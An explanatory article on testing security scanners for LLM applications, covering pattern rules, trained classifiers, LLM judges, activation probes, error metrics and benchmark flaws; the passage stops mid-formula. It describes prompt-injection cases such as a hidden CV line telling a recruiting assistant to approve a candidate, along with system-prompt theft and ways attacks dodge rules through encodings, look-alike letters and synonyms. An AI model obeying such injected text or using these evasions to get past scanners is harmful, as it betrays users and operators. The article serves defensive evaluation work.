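# How security scanners for LLM applications are tested: pattern rules, trained classifiers and the limits of benchmarks

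## What a scanner does and what it means to test one

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Developers build applications on it by surrounding it with ordinary software, such as a chat window, a document store, and tools like a calendar or mailbox. The model acts on the text it receives, so people can attack an application by getting text to the model. Many developers therefore add a scanner, which inspects text entering or leaving the model and flags or blocks whatever looks like an attack or a leak. Research papers often call scanners detectors, and companies sell or release them, individually or in sets, as guardrail products. To judge a scanner, it helps to know which texts the testers ran through it and what they counted as a failure.

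### One request and the places where a scanner can sit

In an assistant for recruiters, for example, the developer writes standing instructions for the model, known as the system prompt, which tell it to score candidates against the requirements of a job. A recruiter asks whether a candidate is worth interviewing. The application fetches the candidate's CV from a database and joins the system prompt, the question and the CV into one text for the model. The model may then propose a tool call, such as checking the recruiter's calendar. The application runs the call and adds the tool's output to the text. Finally, the model writes an answer, which the recruiter reads.

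A scanner can sit at each of these handovers. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a page in the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, lists checks on the user's message, retrieved documents, tool calls with their arguments and results, and the model's answer, along with rules that steer the conversation. Checks on the user's message and the answer are the most common. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, offers checks at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool checks are still in preview and work only for agents, meaning applications in which the model picks and uses tools over several steps.

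A scanner checks a model's input mostly for attacks, and its output for forbidden content and leaked data. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a common output check meant to catch theft of the system prompt. Because the operator knows the prompt, software can search each answer for a telltale word or for runs of words that also appear in the prompt.

The handovers a scanner covers depend on settings that are easy to get wrong. In Foundry, the guardrail that a developer assigns to an agent completely replaces the guardrail of the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, an agent's guardrail checks user input and output for violent content but has no such check for tools, so whatever the agent sends to a tool or gets back from it isn't scanned for violence. Similarly, if the recruiting assistant's scanner reads only the recruiter's messages, the CV goes unscanned.

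Flagging a text does not necessarily block it, either. Foundry's controls can annotate a text, or annotate and block it. If they only annotate it, the text still goes through, and a correct detection prevents nothing unless another part of the application acts on it.

### Prompt injection and jailbreak

Suppose a job candidate hides a line in a CV that tells a recruiter's AI assistant to approve the application. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model receives the hidden line with the rest of the text and may follow it. This example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

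The hidden line is a prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the application or its user. This one is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker hid it in material that the model reads. That material could also be a web page, an email or a tool's output. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application. NIST points out that a third party carries out indirect prompt injections, and that the victim is often the user.

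David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, and the difference between them explains why anyone needs a scanner. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so the data never runs as a command. An LLM has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection, and counts detection among several attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. Unlike a parameterised query, which has no error rate, a scanner has to infer from the text whether an instruction is out of place, and it will sometimes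 be wrong.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its safety training forbids. The CV line is not a jailbreak, because recommending a candidate isn't forbidden. Someone who coaxes a model into writing forbidden content, with no application around it, has performed a jailbreak but not an injection. Many real attacks are both, and NIST and OWASP draw the line between them differently. NIST lists jailbreaks and direct prompt injections together as direct prompting attacks, whereas OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for LLM applications, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. OWASP also includes unintentional direct injections, where a user's innocent input happens to change the model's behaviour. Two test datasets labelled "prompt injection" can therefore contain rather different examples, and a scanner's score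 on one is then a poor guide to its score on the other.

### Two tools with the same name

Security people have long used the word "scanner" for two kinds of program. A virus scanner inspects files as they arrive, while a network vulnerability scanner sends probes to a machine to find weaknesses. People in LLM security use the word in both senses, which causes some confusion.

Like a virus scanner, the scanner in the recruiting assistant works at run time, on real traffic, and has to decide about each text. A vulnerability scanner for LLMs is a testing tool that sends a stock of attacks to a model or an application and reports which of them succeeded. *garak* (2024) presents one well-known example, an open-source framework of the same name, as a way for security staff without a background in machine learning to probe a model. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*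 (2024) compared four such tools, and counted more than 20 pairings of an attack with an evaluator in garak and nine in Giskard. The evaluator is the part that decides whether the attack worked. A garak report lists every prompt sent, the model's response and the evaluator's verdict. Confusingly, garak's evaluators are called "detectors", though they only judge a model's replies and don't protect an application.

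A team can use both tools in one test by pointing garak at a model with NeMo Guardrails in front of it, varying the strength of the guardrails, and comparing the results. This measures the model and guardrails together. To measure the run-time scanner by itself, the team doesn't need a model behind it, only a set of texts whose correct labels it already knows.

### Written patterns and trained models

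Scanners check text in two broad ways. A pattern-based scanner applies written rules, such as keywords or regular expressions (formulas that describe patterns in text). A learned scanner uses a model, either one trained on examples of attacks and harmless text or a general language model asked to judge the text. Protect AI's LLM Guard library has both. Its *Regex Scanner* checks a prompt against a list of regular expressions and can block the prompt or redact the matching part. Its *Prompt Injection Scanner* passes the prompt to a small language model that Protect AI trained further on injections and normal prompts, then compares the model's score with a threshold.

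Older branches of security faced the same choice between rules and statistical models. Antivirus programs began with signatures, which are code fragments found in known malware, and later added statistical models that score files nobody has seen before. Intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic, use either written rules for known attacks or models of normal traffic. Statistical models can catch new attacks that signatures miss, but their alarms are harder to explain than a signature match. Neither field settled on one method, and many products combine them.

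### Counting hits and errors

Imagine a small test with 100 attacks and 100 harmless texts. The scanner reads all 200 and flags some of them. Every text ends up in one of four cells, here with invented numbers:

| | Scanner flags it | Scanner lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives, or misses) |
| 100 harmless texts | 5 (false positives, or false alarms) | 95 (true negatives) |

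Three rates summarise the table.

- **Recall** is the share of attacks that the scanner flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remainder, 20%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless texts that the scanner flags: 5 of 100, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that are attacks: 80 of 85, or about 94%.

Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table. Precision combines counts from different rows, so it depends on how many attacks the testers included. The same scanner would have far lower precision on traffic in which attacks are rare.

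Many papers reduce the table further to a single figure, F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This scanner's F1 is about 0.86. A second scanner that catches 90 of the attacks and flags 18 of the harmless texts has nearly the same F1, about 0.87, yet it turns away more than three times as many innocent users. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection scanners, Shire and Kim (2026) object to F1 as the sole measure for similar reasons. False alarms do direct harm in use, they argue, and few evaluations report them separately.

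A miss lets an attack through to the model, while a false alarm blocks a legitimate request. Shire and Kim note that such a block is harder to recover from than a refusal by the model. A model that refuses has processed the request, and the user can sometimes rephrase it or explain it further, whereas text that a scanner blocks never reaches the model.

The counts also depend on what the tester gives the scanner as one "text". *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), a study of three released scanners, uses single prompts for direct injections and jailbreaks. For indirect injections, it uses an instruction inside a host document, because that is how the attack arrives in use. If a tester cuts the hidden line out of the CV and scans it alone, the result is recall on a task the scanner will not have to perform.

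### Why a miss is not yet a successful attack

When the scanner misses the line in the CV, the attack works only if the model obeys it. The model may instead summarise the CV, mention the strange sentence, or ignore it. If the model does obey, it can do only what the application permits, so an assistant that can only display a score does less damage than one that can send invitations. Shire and Kim therefore count an attack in their benchmark as successful once the scanner lets it pass, and they make no claim about what the model would do next.

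The share of all attacks that succeed is the scanner's miss rate multiplied by the share of missed attacks that the model follows. The model's overall rate of following attacks may be a poor estimate of that second number, because the attacks a scanner misses may not be representative of all attacks. NIST warns that scanners built on language models can fail on the same attacks as the models they monitor, in which case the model would follow a larger share of the missed attacks than of attacks in general.

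Biswas checked this on a small scale. He gave two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, documents to summarise that contained indirect injections, with no other defence in place. A program judged success where it could recognise it (an answer in the wrong language, for instance), and a separate language model judged the rest. After subtracting the rate at which the models behaved that way on clean documents, he found that 41% of the injections worked on the larger model and 43% on the smaller. Instructions to replace words with emoji worked every time, while some other kinds worked in only a third to a half of attempts. Injections that the scanners missed worked about as often as those they caught, within the margin of error. This suggests that the misses were representative, and that the invented scanner above, with its 20 misses, would let through about eight working attacks in every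 hundred. The models are small and now old, so the 41% should not be assumed to hold for a current application.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports less even results from a later experiment, which ran 2,000 indirect injections on each of two newer open models. An attack counted as successful only if the response materially did what the attacker wanted, not if it just quoted the injection or warned about it. By that standard, 800 attacks succeeded on a Qwen model and 569 on a Gemma model. The researchers had replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, so these are not natural rates either.

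Gupta and Tembey then tested five detection methods that read the model's internal activity, which requires access to more than its text. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, where 0.5 is chance. On the Qwen model, PIShield, which learns to recognise the presence of an injection, reached 0.90 against failed attacks but only 0.64 against successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention has drifted from the user's task, reached 0.69 against failed attacks and 0.95 against successful ones. On the Gemma model, PIShield again did better on failed attacks and Attention Tracker on successful ones. They had to adapt the methods to their set-up, so the figures do not rank the originals. Even so, the results show that a respectable average can hide the fact that a detector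 does best on attacks that fail anyway.

For the owner of an application, the measure closest to the harm is the attack success rate, found by attacking the complete application and counting the attacks that succeed. It is a poor measure of the scanner, however. Shire and Kim object that it mixes the scanner's behaviour with the model's. If a model that complies with more attacks is placed behind the same scanner, the attack success rate rises but the scanner's recall does not change. The rate also leaves out the harmless requests that the scanner blocked.

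## How pattern-based scanners work and what they catch

The simplest pattern-based scanner is a list of forbidden phrases, which misses a phrase as soon as someone changes its spelling. Better rule engines therefore process a text extensively before checking it for patterns. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) describes one such engine step by step. The engine is part of CASCADE, the authors' own system for applications that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They also ran the engine without CASCADE's other layers.

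### From raw text to a decision

The engine first normalises the text. It converts characters to standard Unicode forms, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, such as Cyrillic, with Latin ones, and changes digits used in place of letters back into letters. It also decodes seven common encodings, including Base64, percent-encoding and HTML entities, because a language model can often interpret encoded text that a regular expression written for English words would not match.

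Normalising can also damage a text, since turning digits into letters garbles a phone number or an access key. The engine therefore tries every pattern on four versions of each input: the original, the normalised text, one with repeated characters squeezed together, and one in lower case.

The engine has 93 patterns, which its developers sorted into seven categories. Indirect injection takes up two of these, a high-risk category with 17 patterns and a low-risk one with 5. Of the rest, 19 patterns look for direct injections, 16 for jailbreaks, 14 for leaks of the system prompt, and 11 each for tool abuse and data theft. Each category has a base score. Another 50 terms, which mean little by themselves, add to a context score. The engine combines all of this into a risk score from 0 to 100.

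Separately, the engine labels each text as a direct injection, an indirect injection, a hybrid or none of these. To choose a label, it looks for words of control ("override", "bypass"), words for sensitive things ("password", "token") and words for rules ("policy", "instructions"). Ordinary work messages contain such words too. For example, a developer might write "explain why this policy overrides the token setting", which has a word from each list. The engine therefore suppresses weak signals when it also finds a marker of routine work, such as "debug", "fix" or "explain".

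The engine flags a text as an attack if its label is anything other than "none" or its risk score exceeds 50. A text with an injection label and a score of 10 is therefore still flagged. If this is a false alarm, raising the cut-off would not remove it, and someone would have to change the word lists instead.

### Speed, repeatable decisions and quick repair

On a laptop, the rule engine took a median of 0.63 milliseconds per text. When CASCADE sent a text to a local language model for review, the request took about 2.5 seconds on average. Rules are fast enough for an application to run on every message, document and tool result, which is harder with a slow scanner. Learned scanners can also be this fast. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) presents a small trained classifier that takes less than a millisecond.

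Rules also give the same answer every time they check the same text. The CASCADE test data happened to contain 1,120 groups of identical texts, and the rule engine made the same decision within every group. The local language model reviewed every text in 360 of these groups and gave differing verdicts in 23, even with its randomness setting at zero. If a user complains about a blocked message, a developer with a rule engine can reproduce the block by running the message again.

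When a pattern-based scanner flags a text, the developer can see why. Vigil, an early open-source scanner, uses rules written in YARA, a format for complex text signatures. According to Gakh and Bahsi's *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), Vigil's YARA check returns a list of the rules that matched. If a rule flags harmless text, the developer can read it, narrow it and test the change without retraining a model.

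One tool repaired in this way is ctxsentry, which uses patterns to search files for prompt injections. According to its page on PyPI, the index of Python packages, changes made after a run on a working repository of 3,300 files cut findings from 733 to 5, and the tool still caught every attack in its own benchmark. Contributors must keep the tool at 100% recall and zero false positives on that benchmark, so a perfect score shows only that the latest change did not break anything and is a weak guide to performance on new text.

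### Secrets and personal data

Pattern rules work well on data with a fixed format. CASCADE checks model output against patterns for five kinds of credential, including GitHub tokens and Amazon access key identifiers, which start with AKIA. Rules also suit payment card numbers, because the last digit is a checksum of the others and a program can use it to discard about nine in ten random digit strings of the right length. Invisible characters have known Unicode numbers, so a scanner can find them by exact lookup. Some of them have legitimate uses in emoji and in languages such as Persian, though, so finding one does not prove an attack.

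Many secrets have no known prefix, so the guard also looks for long strings of Base64-like characters with a Shannon entropy above 4.5 bits per character. If each distinct character $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the string, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. Entropy is high when many different characters appear about equally often, as in a random key. A string of $n$ characters can reach at most $\log_2 n$ bits per character, so a key shorter than 23 characters stays below the threshold however random it is.

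The guard also has a cruder part, a list of words such as "password", "token" and "secret", which produced the measured result. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had no model output in their test data, so CASCADE ran the guard on the first 100 characters of each input. It blocked 27 requests that the rest of the system had allowed, and 23 of them were harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password and a request for advice on choosing strong ones. The guard blocked 20 of the 21 harmless texts that had a listed word in those 100 characters.

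This result concerns the word list, since 24 of the 27 cases contained a listed word and the other three contained fragments of code. The test therefore doesn't measure how many leaked keys the credential patterns would catch. It does show how much the two kinds of rule differ, although both are called secret scanning. A pattern for an access key matches the secret itself, while the word "password" mostly appears when people talk about secrets.

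Pattern rules can also catch only some kinds of personal data. Card numbers and email addresses have a form that a rule can describe, but a name or an account of someone's illness does not. Names such as "Rose" and "Mark" are also ordinary words. CASCADE's guard does not check for personal data.

### The Tallinn tests of Vigil, Rebuff and LLM Guard

One of the first comparisons of prompt injection scanners was a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, *Performance Comparison of Early Prompt Injection Detection Solutions* (Gakh, 2024). Gakh tested LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff, another open-source scanner. He built an application for asking questions about documents and generated 5,081 prompts that made it reveal its system prompt. These prompts fell into eight classes by technique. The test included only 50 harmless prompts.

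Vigil's YARA rules and Rebuff's heuristics, which compare a prompt with known malicious phrases, had identical results. Each caught every attack in two classes and none in the other six. The attacks in those two classes contained a plainly spelled instruction to ignore earlier instructions, which is the pattern the rules match. Neither rule set flagged a harmless prompt.

These results amount to a recall of 39%, but that figure depends on how many prompts Gakh generated for each class. The two detected classes had 1,000 prompts each, while one of the missed classes had 60. With equal numbers in all eight classes, the same rules would have a recall of 25%.

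Gakh and Bahsi repeated the test in 2025 with 11 classes of 1,000 attacks each and 1,000 harmless prompts. They expected the YARA rules to catch three classes, or 27.3% of the attacks, but measured 24.8% because some attacks used a synonym missing from the rules. The word would take a minute to add once someone noticed it was missing. Rebuff's heuristics lacked the same word but caught 33% of the attacks, with no false alarms. They caught more than YARA because their looser matching also detected some attacks with altered spelling, though these scored barely above the threshold. They were also far slower than YARA.

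To detect leaks of the system prompt, Vigil and Rebuff also put a random string, called a canary word, in front of it and checked the model's answers for that string. Gakh found that, across thousands of successful leaks, Vigil's check caught none and Rebuff's caught one, because the model usually repeated the system prompt without the canary. When Gakh moved the canary into the middle of the system prompt, Rebuff's check caught about half of the leaks, while Vigil's still caught almost none. Searching for an exact string causes almost no false alarms here, but it misses any leak that leaves the string out.

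Gakh also scored each tool as a whole, after tuning some settings of Vigil and Rebuff. The table below adds an imaginary scanner that flags every prompt. The shares of attacks caught are derived from the accuracy figures in the thesis.

| | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged, of 50 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 70% | 1 | 0.822 |
| Vigil | 82% | 0 | 0.901 |
| Rebuff | 99% | 22 | 0.991 |
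| Flag everything | 100% | 50 | 0.995 |

The useless scanner gets the best F1 score because there are about a hundred attacks for every harmless prompt, so false alarms hardly affect the result. Gakh and Bahsi recognised this problem in their later paper and chose thresholds with a measure that gives precision much more weight. All 22 of Rebuff's false alarms came from GPT-3.5, a general language model that Rebuff asked to rate each prompt, rather than from its rules.

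These results are out of date. AppSec Santa, a site about security tools, reports that Rebuff's last release was in January 2024 and that its repository has been archived and unmaintained since 16 May 2025. Vigil's latest release was an alpha version in December 2023, according to RepositoryStats, and as of spring 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, showed no code changes after January 2024. In *Vigil*, a Help Net Security article from November 2023, the tool's creator, Adam Swanda, called it more a demonstration of what was possible than something he expected people to use directly in production. LLM Guard switched to a newer classifier while Gakh was still writing, so the 70% applies to the older one.

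### Rule sets from 2026

Newer rule sets vary widely. The CASCADE engine caught 61% of 3,479 attacks and flagged 6% of 1,521 harmless texts, but it was developed on the same texts, which probably inflates the result. About two thirds of the texts were copies of others, placed inside one of five fixed frames that imitate a tool call. The four frames used for attacks contained suspicious phrases of their own. On the 1,255 distinct texts without a frame, the engine caught 43% of the attacks and still flagged 6% of the harmless texts.

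The frames had a stranger effect on a second set of rules. By comparing logs, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş discovered that the full CASCADE system used a different rule module from the engine they had tested alone, with the same decision formula but different outputs. When they compared texts with their framed copies, the two rule sets performed almost identically on the texts without frames, each flagging about 43% of the attacks and 6% of the harmless texts. But the second module flagged all 747 harmless texts that had a frame. It therefore looks far more aggressive over the whole dataset, where it caught 84% of the attacks and flagged 53% of the harmless texts. Comparing the two on their overall scores would mainly measure how they react to five pieces of boilerplate. The mix-up also limits the claim that rules are easy to inspect, because the researchers had described one set of rules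 while running another.

Corll reports a much lower recall of 14.1% for a layer of 75 handwritten patterns covering ten categories of attack. The layer had 99.2% precision, while Corll's trained classifier had 88.5% precision and 96.0% recall. The test set had 248 attacks and 276 harmless texts, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Corll concludes that prompt injection is too varied for static rules.

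The direction of this result is believable, but the size of the gap is less certain. Both scanners are Corll's own, and the paper argues for the classifier. The classifier was also trained on 5,000 examples covering the same languages and types of attack as the test set, although no text appeared in both. The 99.2% precision reported for the rules is impossible on a test set with 248 attacks. A recall of 14.1% would mean 35 hits, so precision would be 100% with no false alarms and at most 97.2% with any. The figures for the rules may come from a different, larger test set, in which case the two scanners' results are not directly comparable.

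PIDS-Bench, by Shire and Kim, reports the lowest recall, for a small rule set tested alongside learned scanners. The rules use keywords and regular expressions to detect instruction overrides, system prompt extraction, role-play and encoded text. Any match flags the prompt, with no scoring. On ordinary test data, where the harmless texts did not resemble attacks, the rule set had a precision of 1.0 but a recall of only 0.035. On a separate set of harmless prompts that did resemble attacks, covering security and similar topics, it flagged 337 of 1,472, or 23%.

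Shire and Kim wrote these rules before the evaluation and did not adjust them afterwards. They call the result a lower bound and not a competitive baseline, so it would be unfair to treat 3.5% as the recall of rules in general. The 61% for CASCADE is too high as a general estimate because its developers could see the test data. A fairer trial would test a large rule set maintained by a security team on attacks collected after the rules were last updated, which none of these studies did.

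### Why rules fail on meaning

A pattern rule matches wording, but people can make the same request in very different words. "It's cold in here" may be a request to close the window, although it contains neither "close" nor "window". A list of phrases for that request could grow for years and still be incomplete. Normalising the text doesn't help, because nothing is misspelled or encoded.

The CASCADE results by category fit this explanation. The engine caught 92% of the attacks labelled as data theft, which tend to name the data to be stolen, but only 53% of those labelled "semantic attack". That second category made up 62% of the attacks it missed. The labels are loose because they came from the dataset's sources without definitions, and the frames affect these figures too.

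The opposite error is flagging harmless text because it contains a listed phrase. Suppose a lecturer asks an assistant to proofread a slide that quotes a well-known injection. The slide contains the same phrase as an attack, but the request around it makes it harmless. A regular expression can look for nearby words such as "example" or "quote", much as the CASCADE engine looks for "debug" and "explain", but an attack can also contain these words, and harmless text can lack them. The ctxsentry page lists both errors among the tool's limitations: it can miss a new paraphrase, and it will flag harmless documentation about prompt injection.

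Reducing missed attacks tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa. Adding a synonym to the rules catches more attacks but also flags more harmless sentences, while narrowing a rule so that it no longer flags the lecturer lets some attacks through. This conflict is mild for access keys, because people rarely write a string of that form by accident, but it is worse for ordinary verbs like "ignore" and "reveal", which are common in harmless text.

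## How learned scanners work, and what adding rules to them gains

To build a learned scanner, developers collect texts, label each one as an attack or harmless, and run a training program that adjusts a model until its output mostly agrees with the labels. The model can pick up on combinations of words that no rule author thought of, but it also picks up mistakes in the labels.

### From labelled examples to a score

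The training labels determine what a scanner looks for. The first version of Prompt Guard, Meta's small open classifier, was meant to detect any attempt to divert a model from its goal. According to *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's paper on its guardrail system, this raised too many false alarms, because whether an instruction is out of place depends on what the user and the application want, and the classifier had no information about either. Meta therefore narrowed Prompt Guard 2 to jailbreak attempts that it can detect with high confidence. A team that mainly worries about instructions hidden in emails should know that Prompt Guard 2 has a narrower scope than its name suggests.

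To process a text, software first cuts it into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Odd spacing can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, so in Prompt Guard 2 Meta also made this step more resistant to such manipulation.

The tokens then go into an encoder, a neural network that turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the tokens around it. An encoder doesn't write text and can be far smaller than a chat model. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a comparison of released scanners, found that most scanners from 2023 to 2025 used an encoder called DeBERTa-v3. Newer scanners use other encoders or small language models.

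The encoder has already learned general patterns of language from ordinary text. To fine-tune it, developers add a small output layer with one output per label and continue training on their labelled examples. For each example, the training program calculates a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. For a real attack, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives the attack label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1, so confident mistakes change the model most. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) describes a DeBERTa scanner that sorts texts into 22 categories and was trained with six passes through its examples in batches of 32.

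In a scanner with two labels, the output layer produces a number $z_a$ for "attack" and $z_h$ for "harmless". A function called softmax turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_a}}{e^{z_a} + e^{z_h}}$$

With outputs of 2 and −1, the score is 0.95. The scanner flags the text if the score exceeds the threshold. *RAISED* (2026), a study of defences for agents, ran Prompt Guard 2 on every tool response with a threshold of 0.5. The study replaced each flagged response in full with a notice that data had been omitted, so if one sentence caused a false alarm, the agent would lose the whole web page.

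A classifier's score may not be the probability of an attack, even though it looks like one. Biswas found the threshold at which each of three released classifiers flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset. It was 0.028 for ProtectAI's classifier, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 0.021 for the smaller one. Harmless prompts in that dataset therefore rarely scored as high as 0.03, even though 0.03 looks low.

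Biswas stresses that the classifiers labelled the attacks they missed as harmless with very high confidence, giving them average scores within 0.01 of zero. These scores are low partly because of the thresholds, since any attack missed at a threshold of 0.028 must score below 0.028. The average over all attacks, caught or missed, is more informative. For hidden instructions that change a model's behaviour without asking for anything harmful, the larger Prompt Guard 2 gave an average score of only 0.003. The classifiers also score the text as a whole, and Biswas found that the same instruction can score quite differently alone and inside a document.

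### Documents longer than the limit

Encoders accept a limited number of tokens. The scanners in *Passing the Test You Trained On* had limits between 512 and 2,048 tokens, and Semalith's developers trained it on inputs of at most 256 tokens. In English, 512 tokens are very roughly 400 words, so many emails fit but a long CV does not.

The simplest solution is to cut the text off at the limit. If the recruiting assistant's scanner does this, a hidden line on the third page of a CV never reaches the classifier. Cutting text can also spoil a test. Biswas put each indirect injection at the end of a host document and cut inputs to 512 tokens. If the software kept the beginning of each text, which is the usual default, the classifier never received the injections in longer documents, and the test counted them as misses.

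The alternative is to split the document into pieces, score each piece, and flag the document if any piece exceeds the threshold. This takes more computing time and gives the scanner more chances to be wrong. If it flags a share $f$ of harmless pieces and its errors on different pieces are independent, it flags a harmless document of $n$ pieces with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a scanner has a 1% false-positive rate per piece and its errors are independent, a document of 20 pieces has an 18% chance of a false alarm. The real figure is probably lower, because pieces of the same document resemble each other. Even so, a false-positive rate measured on short prompts is unlikely to hold for long reports.

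Splitting can also cut an instruction in half, leaving two pieces that both look harmless. Developers can reduce this risk by overlapping the pieces. The length and overlap of the pieces are part of the scanner, so a tester who changes them is testing a different scanner. *Passing the Test You Trained On* therefore ran each scanner as its documentation prescribes.

### Word counts, small encoders and activation probes

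A learned scanner doesn't need a neural network. A much simpler design counts the words in a text and applies logistic regression, which learns one weight per word:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs, $w_i$ is its weight, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose training gave "reveal" a weight of 1.2, "password" 0.8 and "recipe" −1.5, with a constant of −2. A text with one "reveal" and one "password" scores 0.5, and adding "recipe" lowers the score to 0.18. This scanner needs only the text and runs easily on an ordinary processor, and anyone can inspect its weights. But it ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score. Counting pairs or triples of words helps, but only with words that are close together.

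Small encoders like ProtectAI's model and Prompt Guard 2 consider word order and context, and they also need only the text. Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On a high-end consumer graphics card, Semalith, with 184 million parameters, took 11.6 milliseconds per text. Llama Guard 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Meta trained to classify unsafe content, took 387 milliseconds. Semalith's own developers made this comparison, but one would expect such a gap given the difference in size.

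Most of these classifiers receive a plain string of text, with no record of who wrote which part. Some newer ones accept more information; Sheltron, for example, takes special tokens that mark a text's role and source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) calls Prompt Guard 2 inapplicable to attacks through tools because it has no input for tool definitions. *RAISED* instead gave Prompt Guard 2 the tool's output as text, so the classifier had to judge the output without knowing what the agent had asked for.

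Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, studied a different design, the activation probe. While a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. Fomin trained a logistic regression on the 4,096 activations that Llama-3.1-8B produces in its last layer at the end of the user's message, without changing the language model. The idea is that the activations already capture most of the text's meaning, so a simple classifier may be enough.

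The probe's results depend heavily on where in the input it reads. When Fomin moved the reading position by four tokens, to the end of the input, recall on a set of email injections fell from 71% to 29%, although results on some other datasets improved.

A probe needs access to a model's internal activations, so it can't be used on models that a team can reach only through a provider's interface. If the application already runs an open model, that model computes the activations anyway, and the probe adds almost no computation. Otherwise, Fomin suggests running a smaller open model alongside the main one just for scanning. Processing every text with that second model takes much more computation than running a small encoder.

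### Asking a language model to judge

Developers can also ask a general language model whether a text contains a prompt injection. This requires no training examples, and developers can explain in the prompt what the application is for.

The developer can take the model's written answer as the verdict or calculate a score from its probabilities. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Biswas and the *Passing the Test You Trained On* researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible answers at that point:

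$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

This gives a judge an adjustable threshold, like that of any other classifier. It works only if the developer can see the probabilities, which some hosted models do not return.

In Biswas's test, a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B caught 69% of direct injections, while the three small encoders caught between 16% and 47%, with thresholds set for the same 1% false-positive rate. But a judge takes far more computation to run, since even a one-word answer requires a pass through billions of parameters.

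A general model may also apply the wrong definition of an attack. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google researchers tested judges that had not been fine-tuned to detect prompt injection. They suspected that one of these, ShieldGemma, which was trained to recognise harmful content, flagged the harmless test texts because they were spam emails. They concluded that a low false-positive rate requires fine-tuning on injections specifically. They also warned that a judge may follow instructions in the text it checks, and Biswas found that this made his judge miss more attacks.

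The wording of the judge's prompt can matter more than any of this. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four prompts and tested each on the same 10,054 texts, drawn from three datasets of indirect injections and three of harmless text.

| Prompt for the judge | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question without examples | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Question that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
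| Three examples included | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Judge told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The prompt that named the attack did better than the plain question on both figures. The security analyst prompt mostly made the model flag more text, whether or not it was harmful. The model then flagged 41% of the prompts in OpenOrca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and 91% of harmless emails. Even if it caught every injection in such emails, it would flag attacks only nine percentage points more often than harmless emails, which makes it useless for an email assistant.

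Fomin also tried a fifth prompt, which asked the model to reason step by step. On the attack texts, the model always reached the length limit before giving a verdict. Anyone who deploys a judge must decide how to handle texts that get no verdict, since letting an attack through for this reason is still a miss.

Fomin's probe caught 68% of the injections in the same texts, with a false-positive rate of 3.4%. The best judge caught 46% at a similar false-positive rate. Fomin argues that a judge is also less flexible, because each prompt gives one fixed balance between misses and false alarms. That is true of judges that write out their answers, but not of judges scored by the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The comparison covers one fairly small model from 2024 and four prompts, so it doesn't show that probes beat judges in general. It does show that describing a scanner as "a language model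 as judge" is incomplete, and that its test results are hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

### The arithmetic of a second layer

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reviewed open-source tools for detecting prompt injection. All the widely used ones relied on some combination of written patterns, a trained classifier, and a search for similar known attacks. The methods' separate scores are not enough to determine how much combining them helps.

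Suppose a set of rules has a recall of 14% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The application blocks a text if either of them flags it. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two recalls and $r_{12}$ is the share of attacks that both catch, the combined recall is

$$r = r_1 + r_2 - r_{12}$$

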